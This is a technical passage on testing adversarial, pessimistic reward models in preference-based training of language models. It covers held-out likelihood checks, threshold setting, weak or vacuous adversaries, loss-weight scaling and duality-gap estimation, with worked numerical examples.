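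1. Compute the average drop on the training comparisons.
2. Compute it again on held-out comparisons that neither player has seen.
3. Put a bootstrap interval around both numbers by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the drop, repeating this about 1,000 times and keeping the middle 95% of the results.
4. Record the pairwise accuracy (the share of comparisons with a positive margin) and the distribution of margins for both reward functions, separately for each type of prompt.

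Each bootstrap draw should use the same comparisons for both reward functions. A comparison that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels when their log-losses are subtracted. If the per-comparison differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 400 held-out comparisons give an interval of about ±0.02, and 10,000 give about ±0.004.

This check needs preference comparisons that neither player has seen. That excludes prompts on which the policy generated responses during training, since the adversary was lowering rewards on those prompts, and responses that an imitation loss taught the policy to copy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) split a set of dialogue comparisons into one half for the reward model and another for the policy. A developer who does the same needs a third part for this check.

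The training and held-out drops are most useful together. In a small parametric model, let $e$ be the proxy reward's error, $s$ the adversary's shift away from the proxy, and $I$ the information matrix of the training data. Near the true reward, the expected held-out drop per comparison is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\tfrac12\, s^\top I s + s^\top I e\Big).$$

The first term equals the training drop. The second averages to zero if the shift is unrelated to the proxy's errors, and is negative if the adversary lowers rewards that the proxy set too high. A held-out drop well above the training drop therefore suggests that the adversary has memorized its training comparisons.

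Xu and colleagues prove that a reward function that exactly solves the penalized problem for a fixed policy gives that policy the lowest value among all reward functions that fit the data at least as well. This is true for any $\lambda$, including one so small that the fit is terrible. Their argument that the reward model is a credible worst case therefore depends on its measured loss, which they don't report. A held-out loss would support the argument much better than a training loss.

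### Why accuracy misses a shrunken reward

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, but the adversary can improve its objective by changing the margin's size. If the policy beats the baseline under the current reward, scaling all rewards towards zero lowers the policy's value relative to the baseline without changing any ranking.

This happens in the example with A, B and C as the weight $\lambda$ on the log-likelihood falls. The table gives the exact solution of the penalized game, with B's reward fixed at 0.

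| $\lambda$ | Reward of A | Reward of C | Accuracy | Likelihood drop | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.85 | 1.10 | 70% | 0 | 100% C |
| 0.206 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 70% | 0.54 | 92% A, 8% C |
| 0.103 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70% | 2.0 | 94% A, 6% C |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 70% | 8.0 | 95% A, 5% C |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | all ties | 8.75 | 20% A, 1% C, 79% B |

At $\lambda = 0.05$ the adversarial reward is as accurate as the proxy, but it gives A only a 51% chance of beating B, even though A won 70 of 100 comparisons. The drop of 8 in log-likelihood shows this poor fit.

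To check whether an adversary has only shrunk the rewards, a developer can multiply them by the constant that gives the best likelihood. At $\lambda = 0.05$ that constant is about 22, and it cuts the drop from 8.0 to 0.02. As with AdvPO's rescaling, the size of the rewards affects which policy is best only if there is a KL penalty. Dividing the reward by 22 then has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight by 22, so a run like this may resist overoptimization only because its KL penalty has become much stronger.

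Averages can also hide a large change in a small part of the data. Suppose the adversary moves the margin from 1 to −3 on 1% of comparisons, all about medication doses, and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy falls by one percentage point and the average log-loss rises by 0.027, which may look harmless, but the reward now strongly favours the wrong answers about doses. The lowest margins for each type of prompt would reveal this. Whether such a reversal is plausible depends on how many comparisons of that type the data contain.

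### Setting the threshold

For small parametric models, statistics has a standard answer. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the maximum-likelihood estimate of such a model is approximately normal around the true parameters, with a covariance given by the inverse of the information matrix. Twice the likelihood drop of the true parameters is then approximately the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, where $d$ is the number of parameters that comparisons can identify. This sum has a chi-squared distribution, so the likelihood-ratio rule sets the radius at half its 95th percentile:

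$$\zeta = \tfrac12\,\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}.$$

The radius is 1.92 for one parameter and 3.00 for two. The example has two free rewards, so its radius of 2 corresponds to a confidence level of about 86%. This level is rough, because C has only four comparisons and the normal approximation needs many more.

The rule doesn't work for large networks because the radius grows roughly as $d/2$. The last layer of a reward model built on LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights, which gives a radius of about 2,120. Counting all seven billion parameters gives about 3.5 billion. But a reward function that is zero everywhere can't have a drop of more than $N\ln 2$, or about 69,000 for 100,000 comparisons. With all parameters counted, the rule would therefore accept a reward function that predicts nothing. Theoretical radii based on the size of the model class have a similar problem. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues'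 measure of size also grows in proportion to the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

The rule's assumptions also fail. A network that can fit every recorded choice has no finite maximum-likelihood solution, since larger margins always raise the likelihood. Developers stop training long before the loss approaches zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for instance, describes reward models whose training stopped once the loss reached 0.3. The "maximum-likelihood" proxy is then whatever model existed when training stopped, and an adversary that continues training on the same comparisons can have a negative training drop. Liu, Shi and Sun consider valid inference largely an open problem when rewards depend on the prompt, data are collected adaptively and annotators differ.

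A more practical yardstick is how much the held-out likelihood varies when the developer simply trains the reward model again:

1. Train about 20 new reward models with the proxy's recipe, each with a new random seed and a bootstrap resample of the training comparisons.
2. Compute each model's held-out drop relative to the proxy.
3. Use the largest of these drops, or their 95th percentile, as the threshold.

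This procedure is a good choice because it reproduces the likelihood-ratio radius in a small parametric model. There, when models are refitted to bootstrap resamples, their drops in training log-likelihood also follow the distribution of half a chi-squared variable, so the 95th percentile of the drops equals the radius. For a large network, the procedure still gives a usable threshold as long as the drops are measured on held-out comparisons. Changing only the seed gives a stricter threshold but ignores the uncertainty from limited data.

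The adversarial reward passes if the whole bootstrap interval for its drop in fit lies below the threshold, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the threshold, the developer needs more held-out comparisons. A drop near zero passes even if the adversary is too weak to matter.

Published results suggest that such thresholds would be tight. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, though the spread of likelihood could be larger. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten models trained in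 the same way also disagreed by more than a constant offset. The adversarial reward can therefore satisfy a tight limit on held-out fit and still vary widely on responses unlike those in the data, where pessimism is supposed to act.

Retraining probably understates the uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty sets computed from preference data leave out uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining, so it helps to include other base models where available. They also found errors shared by every model in a group, such as scoring overly long answers too highly, which retraining on the same data would not reveal.

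### How an adversary becomes vacuous

An adversary is vacuous if its worst case is no longer informative about the true reward. The simplest cause is giving the preference loss too little weight. In the example, once $\lambda$ falls below $1/21 \approx 0.048$, the adversarial reward at the solution is zero for all three responses. The policy then answers A with probability $20\lambda$, C with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise gives the baseline answer B. The table shows that as $\lambda$ falls from 0.206 to 0.05, the drop rises from 0.54 to 8 but the policy barely changes, so a benchmark score would not reveal the problem.

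A missing baseline has the same effect without reducing the likelihood of the preference data, because the adversary can lower every reward for a prompt by the same amount. Subtracting a baseline prevents this only if the policy and the baseline answer the same prompts. If their responses come from separate sets of prompts, the adversary can lower all rewards on the policy's prompts and raise all rewards on the baseline's prompts without changing any margin. It is a warning sign if the rewards of chosen and rejected responses fall together while the preference loss stays flat. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered these arbitrary per-prompt constants when combining reward models, and dealt with them by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. In an adversarial game, this penalty would limit the constants only for prompts that appear in the comparisons.

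Memorization is harder to detect. A network large enough to distinguish its training responses from others can preserve every recorded margin while lowering the reward of everything else, so its training drop is zero. If it gives all unfamiliar responses the same low reward, it assigns probability 1/2 to each response in a held-out comparison, and the check detects the rise in held-out loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But if it subtracts the same large amount from the reward of every unfamiliar response, the held-out margins don't change, and the held-out drop is zero too.

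To test whether the adversary penalizes any text it has not seen before, a developer can generate new responses to the training prompts from the same models that wrote the recorded ones. If the adversary lowers the rewards for these responses about as much as it does for the policy's, it is probably penalizing unseen text in general, and its scores are weak evidence about the policy.

#### A response that nobody compared

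Some of this freedom remains even without memorization. If the example had a fourth response, D, that nobody had compared with anything, its reward $r_D$ would not appear in the log-likelihood, so every value of $r_D$ would fit the data equally well.

Suppose that no reward may be lower than $-R$, measured from B. If the policy answers D with probability $q$ and otherwise uses the 94/6 mixture of A and C, its worst case at a drop of 2 is

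$$(1-q)\times 0.44 - qR.$$

With $R = 5$, the policy can answer D about 8% of the time before its worst case falls below the baseline. With $R = 50$, the limit is about 0.9%. Only the assumed bound on rewards limits how bad D can look, so without one, any positive $q$ makes the worst case minus infinity. The preference data don't determine which bound, if any, to use, and D may well be the best of the four responses.

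The baseline may also answer D sometimes. Let $U$ be the set of responses that nobody compared. If the adversary can set each of their rewards anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, they contribute

$$\min_r \sum_{y\in U}\big[\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big]\,r(y) = -R\sum_{y\in U}\big|\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big|$$

to the policy's worst case. The policy loses value if it answers D more often than the baseline, because the adversary can make D terrible. It also loses value if it answers D less often, because the adversary can make D excellent. As $R$ grows, the best policy has to match the baseline on every response that nobody compared. For a language model, that is nearly every possible response. If the baseline is the set of chosen responses in the data, as it often is, the policy retreats to imitating the data.

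The same thing happens with the RPO loss of Liu and colleagues when a very large $\eta$ makes the preference term negligible beside the imitation term. The resulting policy might be good if the chosen responses are good, but ordinary supervised training would have produced it without an adversary.

A real network can't lower D's reward as freely as this formula allows, because it can't set the reward of each text separately. Lowering D's reward also lowers the rewards of responses that the network represents similarly, and some of those may appear in the comparisons. In AdvPO, for example, if D's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to all the embeddings in the data, the adversary can lower D's reward by at most $b/\sqrt{c}$. The small constant $c$ then limits the drop in place of $R$.

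Since the likelihood drop cannot reveal this problem, the developer should freeze the policy, double the bound $R$ and retrain the adversary, preferably from several new initializations. If the penalty on the policy also roughly doubles, the bound is determining the worst case and the preference data have little effect on it.

### A slightly worse fit and better policies

A recent experiment bears on how strict the threshold should be. It suggests that a reward model can fit held-out comparisons slightly worse than the ordinary one and still be better for training a language model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist manipulated text. They altered responses with misspellings, swapped words and inserted sentences, and penalized the reward model whenever an altered response scored higher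 than the original. They also perturbed the numerical representations of the words. They ran this training at medium and high strength, then used the resulting reward models to train language models.

| 8-billion-parameter reward model | Held-out loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.157 | 66.9% |
| Medium strength | 0.154 | 67.8% |
| High strength | 0.158 | 67.1% |

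Tamber and colleagues had an AI judge compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. At the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with the high-strength reward model won 46.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 42.5%. At the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, but there was no significant difference between the high-strength and medium-strength policies. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the reference model.

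The result is a reason not to set the threshold at exactly zero, but the difference in fit is tiny. The 8-billion-parameter model's held-out loss was 0.001 higher, and its benchmark accuracy was slightly better. Tamber and colleagues do not report how much the loss varies between training runs. Among their 3-billion-parameter models, the high-strength version had a lower held-out loss than the ordinary one (0.182 against 0.184). The 8-billion-parameter model would quite likely pass a threshold based on retraining.

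The experiment also provides little evidence about how large a drop in fit is acceptable for a pessimistic reward, because the experiment's adversary changes the texts rather than choosing among reward functions. The training objective does not include the policy's value, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy learns. The method also adds information that the preference data lack: misspelling an answer or inserting an irrelevant sentence should not raise its score. A max–min adversary has no such information and lowers the reward of whatever the policy does more often than the baseline, whether or not that behaviour is a mistake.

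## Checking that the adversary is strong enough to change the policy

An adversarial reward can fit the preference data well because it has hardly moved from the proxy. If the adversary is too weak or too constrained to change which policy is best, training produces the same policy as ordinary reward maximization, even though the code still trains two players and logs an adversarial loss.

The example with A, B and C shows this if the allowed likelihood drop is 0.02 instead of 2. Against a policy that always answers C, the adversary lowers C's reward from 1.10 to about 0.87. Against a policy that always answers A, it lowers A's reward from 0.85 to about 0.80. C still has the better worst case, so the policy still chooses C. This is a solution of the game, because neither player can gain by changing its move, but the adversary has not changed the policy. The policy first changes at an allowed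 drop of about 0.025, where C's reward falls to 0.85, the proxy reward of A. With two free rewards, an allowed drop of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence level of about 2%, so this adversary explores almost none of the reward functions consistent with the data.

### How an adversary loses its effect

The simplest cause is too small a radius or too large a weight on the preference loss. In the penalized form of the example, the adversary stops lowering C's reward where $3 - 4\sigma(r_C) = 1/\lambda$. C's reward reaches 0.85 at $\lambda = 5$, so for any larger $\lambda$ the policy always answers C.

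A low learning rate has the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained their adversarial reward model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, with a learning rate 100 times lower than their PPO learning rate. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, but one optimizer step at their learning rate changes a weight by roughly 0.00000003. If the code stores weights only in bfloat16, rounding erases the step. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, but it's still worth checking that the adversary's weights differ from the proxy's at all.

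An adversary that takes too few steps per policy update may move in the right direction but always lag behind the policy. If the adversary has only a few adjustable weights, a developer can plot them over training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this for simulated traffic control, where the adversary weighs velocity, acceleration and headway. A line that stays flat from the start while the policy is changing is a sign that the adversary isn't responding.

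The reward class may also be too small. If the reward model in the example can only represent functions in which C's reward is 1.3 times A's, lowering C also lowers A, and C stays ahead until both reach zero, at a drop of about 8.75. No plausible radius would help. A quick test is to remove the preference loss temporarily and train the adversary only to lower the policy's rewards relative to the baseline's. If it still can't lower them, it can't represent the relevant error.

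Finally, code between the reward model and the policy can cancel the adversary's changes. If rewards above 5 count as 5, lowering a response from 8 to 6 has no effect. Dividing by a running standard deviation can weaken the whole signal. Zhang and colleagues found that this deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards shrank and the policy learned poorly. They removed the division, but AdvPO also rescales rewards by a ratio of two running means. That ratio needs monitoring too, because it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons cannot determine. The measurements below should use the rewards that the policy optimizer receives after all this processing.

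### The fall relative to the baseline

Let $f(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)$ be the fall in a response's reward from proxy to adversary. The basic measure of strength is the average fall on the policy's own samples minus the average fall on baseline samples for the same prompts:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[f(x,y)].$$

This is exactly the amount by which the adversary has lowered the policy's value relative to the baseline.

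The subtraction matters because a uniform fall has no effect on the policy. If the adversary lowers every response to a prompt by the same amount $c(x)$, all differences between responses stay the same, and so does the best policy. The amount also drops out of the average policy gradient, since

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x) = c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = 0.$$

The mean adversarial reward might therefore fall steeply while the adversary does nothing useful. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same ambiguity by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed "calibration" policy, which serves the same purpose as the baseline.

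In the penalized form, $F$ also helps to distinguish an adversary with too large a $\lambda$ from one that has not trained for long enough. An adversary at its best response must do at least as well as it would by keeping the proxy reward, so

$$F \ge \lambda\,[\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r_{\text{adv}})].$$

Near the proxy, where the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, the ratio of $F$ to $\lambda$ times the drop is about 2 at a best response. In the solved example, the two values are 0.42 and 0.21. If an adversary has gone only a quarter of the way to its best response, $F$ is a quarter as large and the drop is a sixteenth as large, so the ratio is 8. A small $F$ with a ratio near 2 suggests that $\lambda$ is too large, while a small $F$ with a much higher ratio suggests too little training. A ratio of 2 shows only that the adversary has moved the right distance in the direction it took, and another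 direction may still be better. The comparison also assumes that the proxy is close to its maximum likelihood.

A substantial $F$ doesn't guarantee that the policy changes. At a drop of 0.02, the adversary cuts C's 1.10 advantage over the baseline by 0.23, about a fifth, and C still wins.

### Larger falls where comparisons are scarce

Pessimism should act mainly where the data provide little evidence. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) explains that each preference label is a random draw, so estimated preferences fluctuate most for poorly covered responses. In the example, a drop of 0.02 lets the adversary lower C alone by 0.23 but A alone by only 0.04.

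For a language model, a developer can estimate scarcity from the proxy's embeddings:

1. For each prompt, subtract the average embedding of the baseline responses from the embedding of each policy response. Call the difference $d$.
2. Build a matrix $D$ by summing the outer products of the embedding differences between chosen and rejected responses in the data, plus a small multiple of the identity.
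3. Compute the uncertainty $\sqrt{d^\top D^{-1} d}$, sort the policy's responses into ten equal groups by this number, and plot the average fall in each group, relative to the baseline.

This matrix uses differences within pairs, unlike AdvPO's. The fall should get larger across the groups. Longer responses may be rarer in the data and easier for the adversary to penalize, so the developer should repeat the plot among responses of similar length. Checking whether this uncertainty also predicts the proxy's actual errors is a separate test that requires a gold reward.

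The relationship won't be exact even for a perfect adversary, because its changes also depend on how often the policy gives each response. At the solution with a drop of 2, A falls by 0.41 and C by 0.66. This contrast is much smaller than we would expect from the data alone, because the policy gives C only 6% of the time. A flat plot is a stronger warning than an uneven one, because it may mean that the adversary is adding about the same amount everywhere, or only noise.

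### A change in the ranking

The most direct measurement asks whether the adversary would change the choice among actual responses. For a few hundred prompts, the developer can collect about 16 candidates each from the reference model, the current policy and a policy trained on the proxy alone. The last group matters most, since it contains the responses that an effective adversary should demote. Both reward functions then score every candidate, and the developer records:

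- how often the top response changes;
- how much adversarial reward the proxy's favourite gives up compared with the adversary's favourite;
- whether the new favourite has lower uncertainty than the old one.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that retrained reward models often disagree even without an adversary, so the count of changed favourites means little by itself. The developer should compute the same numbers for several retrained proxies and check whether the adversary produces a larger or more consistent change. A placebo adversary, trained similarly but without targeting the policy, would be a stricter comparison.

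Xu and colleagues provide good evidence that their adversary changed rankings. They used best-of-$n$ sampling to compare the proxy with the pessimistic reward, again by win rate against human-written summaries.

| Number of samples | Win rate with proxy | Win rate with pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Both columns draw candidates from the same base model, so apart from sampling noise, the difference must come from the ranking. The adversary therefore changed the ranking despite its very low learning rate. But the result doesn't show that pessimism made the new ranking better, since further training on the same data may also have helped.

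With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy can change even if the ranking doesn't, because the best policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If one response's reward falls by 0.1 more than another's, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. That factor is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$, which both Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used in KL-penalized PPO runs. Developers who use a KL penalty should compute these factors as well as the ranking of their candidates.

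### What a weight of 10 means

The same preference-loss weight in a configuration file can make the adversary very strong or ineffective, depending on whether the code sums or averages the loss. In the example, a weight of 10 on the mean loss over 104 comparisons equals $\lambda = 10/104 \approx 0.096$ on the sum. The policy then answers A 94% of the time, at a drop of 2.3. A weight of 10 on the sum leaves C's reward at 0.97, and the policy always answers C.

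The difference is far larger with real datasets. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and the code processes them in batches of 128 and averages the policy's value over prompts.

| Preference loss in the code | Equivalent $\lambda$ at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|
| Mean over the batch | 0.0001 |
| Sum over the batch | 0.0128 |
| Sum over the whole dataset | 10 |

A developer can find out which version the code uses by passing it a batch of comparisons, then the same batch with every comparison duplicated. The loss doubles if the code sums over comparisons and stays the same if it averages them. Gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one step, can add another scaling factor.

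Papers differ in the same way. Mei and colleagues sum the loss and put a weight $\alpha$ on the policy's value, so $\lambda = 1/\alpha$, whereas $\lambda = 1/(\eta N)$ for Liu and colleagues. With 60,000 comparisons, $\alpha = 0.005$ gives $\lambda = 200$, while $\eta = 0.005$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.0033$. Xu and colleagues define the loss as a sum, but their derivation of the training algorithm divides each batch's loss by the batch size, which suggests that their weight of 10 applies to the mean.

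#### Why the theorems use a square root

Let $w = \lambda N$ be the weight on the mean loss, and let $\bar I = I/N$ be the average information per comparison. The earlier formula for the likelihood drop in PbPO then becomes

$$\frac{N\,g^\top \bar I^{-1} g}{2w^2}.$$

If $w$ grows with $\sqrt N$, the drop stays constant as the dataset grows, so the adversary remains equally plausible. If $w$ is fixed, the drop grows in proportion to $N$, and the adversary eventually becomes inconsistent with the data. A fixed weight on the sum eventually makes the adversary too weak to change the policy, as can happen in PbPO.

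| Method | Weight on the preference loss in the theorem | Weight in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | $1/\eta$, growing with $\sqrt N$ | $1/\eta = 200$ for both datasets |
| PET | Growing with $\sqrt N$ | 10 |
| SPAC | Growing with $\sqrt N$ | 1 |

Liu and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.005$ both for a dataset of about 60,000 prompts and for one of about 7,000 comparisons. With $w$ and everything else held fixed, the formula gives a drop about 8.6 times smaller on the smaller dataset. If 0.005 was right for the larger dataset, the square-root rule would give about 0.015 for the smaller one.

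The theorem alone can't determine the right value of $\eta$. Its formula contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ and the logarithm of a measure of the reward class's size. If that logarithm is 100, the formula for 60,000 comparisons gives $\eta \approx 0.014$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 0.000009 when they lie between 0 and 5. The value used in practice falls between the two. Developers can use the theory to adjust a known value for a different dataset size, but they have to find the first value by experiment.

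It is also unclear whether RPO's code weights the imitation loss by $\eta\beta$, as in the published loss, or by 0.005 directly. Under the published loss, with $\eta = 0.005$, the DPO term initially pushes up the log-probability of a chosen response with strength $\beta/2$, so the imitation push is only $2\eta$, or 1%, of the DPO push. The two become equal once the margin between chosen and rejected responses reaches about 5.3. If the code uses 0.005 directly and $\beta$ is 0.01, they are equal from the start, and the implied adversary is 100 times stronger.

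### Sweeping the weight

The developer can't determine the adversary's strength from the configured weight or the theory, and should therefore vary the weight across the range from where the adversary has no effect to where the policy collapses onto the baseline.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) provide a useful model for such a sweep in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic is trained to find estimates that fit the recorded data and make the learned policy look worse than the "behaviour policy" that collected the data. When the weight on the fit is zero, the recorded rewards have no effect and training becomes a form of imitation. In one simulated control task, their method beat the behaviour policy at weights from 0.01 to 10, while a version based on the policy's absolute value worked only in a narrow range of weights. They suggest starting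 from zero and raising the weight gradually, because they prove that the exact solution is never worse than the behaviour policy at any weight, given unlimited data and a rich enough class of estimates.

Preference data give a weaker guarantee. The baseline's relative value is zero under every reward function, so if the true reward $r^*$ is in the class, the exact solution $\hat\pi$ of the penalized game satisfies

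$$V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) - V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{base}}) \ge -\lambda\,[\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r^*)].$$

If the true reward has a likelihood drop of 2, the policy can be at most 0.2 worse than the baseline at $\lambda = 0.1$, but as much as 20 worse at $\lambda = 10$. Starting with a strong adversary and weakening it is still safest.

The table below shows the full sweep for A, B and C. The last column gives each policy's worst value over the plausible set of radius 2, whatever $\lambda$ produced the policy.

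| $\lambda$ | Likelihood drop | Policy | Worst case at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 100% C | −1.0 |
| 5.6 | 0.02 | 100% C | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 77% A, 23% C | 0.32 |
| 0.103 | 2.0 | 94% A, 6% C | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 95% A, 5% C | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 8.75 | 20% A, 1% C, 79% B | 0.09 |

The usable range runs from just below 5, where the policy starts to change, down to about 0.1, where the drop reaches the limit.

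For a language model, a reasonable sweep covers at least four orders of magnitude, with each weight about three times the last and several random seeds at each weight. It should include a run with no adversary and a run that only imitates the baseline, to show the results at both extremes. To save computation, the developer can first train only the reward model at each weight and use it to rerank a fixed set of responses, then train full policies at the most promising weights.

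In a healthy middle range of weights, the held-out drop stays below the threshold, $F$ is clearly positive and larger where comparisons are scarce, and the policy differs from both end runs by more than the variation between seeds. Neighbouring weights should also give similar policies. If the policy jumps from the no-adversary result to the baseline between two weights, the developer should try weights between them. If there is still no middle range, the adversary is probably not distinguishing well-supported responses from poorly supported ones.

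A search over a narrow range of radii can miss an adversary that is too weak to change the policy. AdvPO's penalty is proportional to its radius, so the squared radii of 1 to 15 that Zhang and colleagues tried varied the penalty's strength by a factor of less than four for a given policy. They warn that a small radius may exclude the true reward and a large one may make the policy too cautious, but a range this short may not reach either extreme. Selecting the radius by validation reward also favours a weak adversary if the proxy supplies that reward, because a policy unrestrained by an adversary gets the highest proxy reward. Their other criterion, stable uncertainty, favours a stronger adversary. They report that uncertainty stayed stable with AdvPO but rose considerably with ordinary PPO, which suggests that their chosen radius affected the policy.

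## Estimating the duality gap

An adversary that changed the policy during training may still have stopped short of the worst plausible reward, and the policy may have stopped before it adapted to the adversary. The duality gap adds up these two shortfalls. Let

$$f(\pi,r) = V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

be the policy's value relative to the baseline. In the constrained game, a policy $\pi$ and an adversarial reward $r$ have the gap

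$$\max_{\pi'} f(\pi',r) - \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}_\zeta} f(\pi,r') = \underbrace{f(\pi,r) - \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}_\zeta} f(\pi,r')}_{\text{adversary's gain}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} f(\pi',r) - f(\pi,r)}_{\text{policy's gain}}.$$

The adversary's gain is how much a new adversary could lower the frozen policy's value. The policy's gain is how much a new policy could improve on the current one under the frozen adversarial reward. Both gains are zero only when the current policy and adversary solve the game.

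The table gives the gap for four pairs in the example with A, B and C, at an allowed likelihood drop of 2.

| Policy | Adversarial reward | Value | Adversary's gain | Policy's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | A 0.85, C 1.10 (the proxy) | 1.10 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Always A | A 0.42, C 1.10 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always B | A 0.44, C 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 94% A, 6% C | A 0.44, C 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

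In the top row, the policy is already the best response to the proxy reward, but a fresh adversary could lower C's reward from 1.10 to −1.0. In the second row, the adversary is already the best response to A but leaves C's reward at 1.10, so the policy could gain 0.68 by switching to C.

The estimated gap can be negative if the frozen reward lies outside the plausible set, which is another reason to check the likelihood drop first. For example, the weight $\lambda = 0.05$ shrank the reward to 0.04 for both A and C. No policy can earn more than 0.04 under this reward, but the policy trained against it has a plausible worst case of 0.44, so the estimated gap is $0.04 - 0.44 = -0.40$.

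### Which gain the guarantee depends on

If the true reward is in the plausible set, the policy's true value relative to the baseline is at least its worst-case value over that set, which equals $f(\pi,r)$ minus the adversary's gain. This lower bound doesn't depend on the policy's gain, so a developer who can run only one search should train fresh adversaries against the frozen policy.

The policy's gain matters for the further claim that no other policy has a much higher floor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the gap in a way that makes this clearer. If $v^*$ is the value of the solved game, then

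$$\text{gap} = \big[v^* - \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}_\zeta} f(\pi,r')\big] + \big[\max_{\pi'} f(\pi',r) - v^*\big].$$

The left bracket is the policy's shortfall, and the right bracket is the adversarial reward's. With $v^* = 0.44$, the gap of 2.10 for always answering C divides into 1.44 for the policy and 0.66 for the reward. The gap of 0.68 for always answering A divides into 0.02 for the policy and 0.66 for the reward, so this policy is nearly as good as the solution's even though the policy–reward pair is far from a solution.

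Only the policy's shortfall weakens the guarantee that Zhan and colleagues prove. If the shortfall is 0.1, the policy's worst case is at most 0.1 below any other policy's, and the guarantee loosens by at most 0.1. The duality gap is an upper bound on this shortfall, but sometimes a very loose one.

$v^*$ is unknown in a real run, but a developer can still check whether a large policy gain is a problem. The developer takes the new policy that earns the most under the frozen reward and trains a fresh adversary against it, with at least as much effort as was spent against the old policy. If the new policy's worst case is clearly higher than the old policy's, the old policy was not the pessimistic solution. In the second row of the table, the new policy always answers C. It gains 0.68 against the frozen reward, but its worst case is −1.0, so it should not replace A.

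### Exploitability

Research on game-playing programs uses almost the same measure, called exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds both players' shortfalls and divides by the number of players. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) also takes half the two-player gap. A gap of 0.68 is therefore an exploitability of 0.34, so anyone comparing published numbers should check which measure each paper reports.

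Game researchers adopted the measure because results against particular opponents can mislead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but remain easy to beat. Even an excellent opponent may not reveal how weak a player is. Timbers and colleagues trained a weak agent for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and matched it against a nearly optimal program. The program won only 30% of what the best response could have won, because optimal play in such a game protects a player from losing but does not target the opponent's mistakes.

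A good score under the final adversarial reward, or under one taken from a better run, is also not evidence that the policy will do well under other plausible rewards. For example, under the reward from the solved game, always answering C scores as well as the 94/6 mixture, even though its worst-case score is far lower.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games with millions of decision situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Across about 7,000 training runs, algorithms derived from methods with convergence guarantees did no better than well-tuned general methods such as PPO. A convergence theorem for an idealized algorithm is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the results of its neural-network version. But an exact calculation is infeasible for a language model, because it would have to cover every possible response and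 every plausible setting of the reward network.

### A procedure for a language model

A developer can estimate the gap as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and the adversarial reward. Write down the game they were meant to solve: the likelihood limit, any bound on rewards, the baseline, the KL weight and the distribution of prompts.
2. Divide a set of new prompts into a finding set and a scoring set, and sample responses from the policy and the baseline for both.
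3. Train several fresh adversaries on the finding set, under the same likelihood limit as the original one.
4. Choose the plausible reward that gives the policy the lowest relative value on the finding set, and measure the adversary's gain on the scoring set.
5. Search for the policy's best response to the frozen adversarial reward, and measure the policy's gain on the scoring set.
6. Report both gains separately, with bootstrap intervals over prompts.

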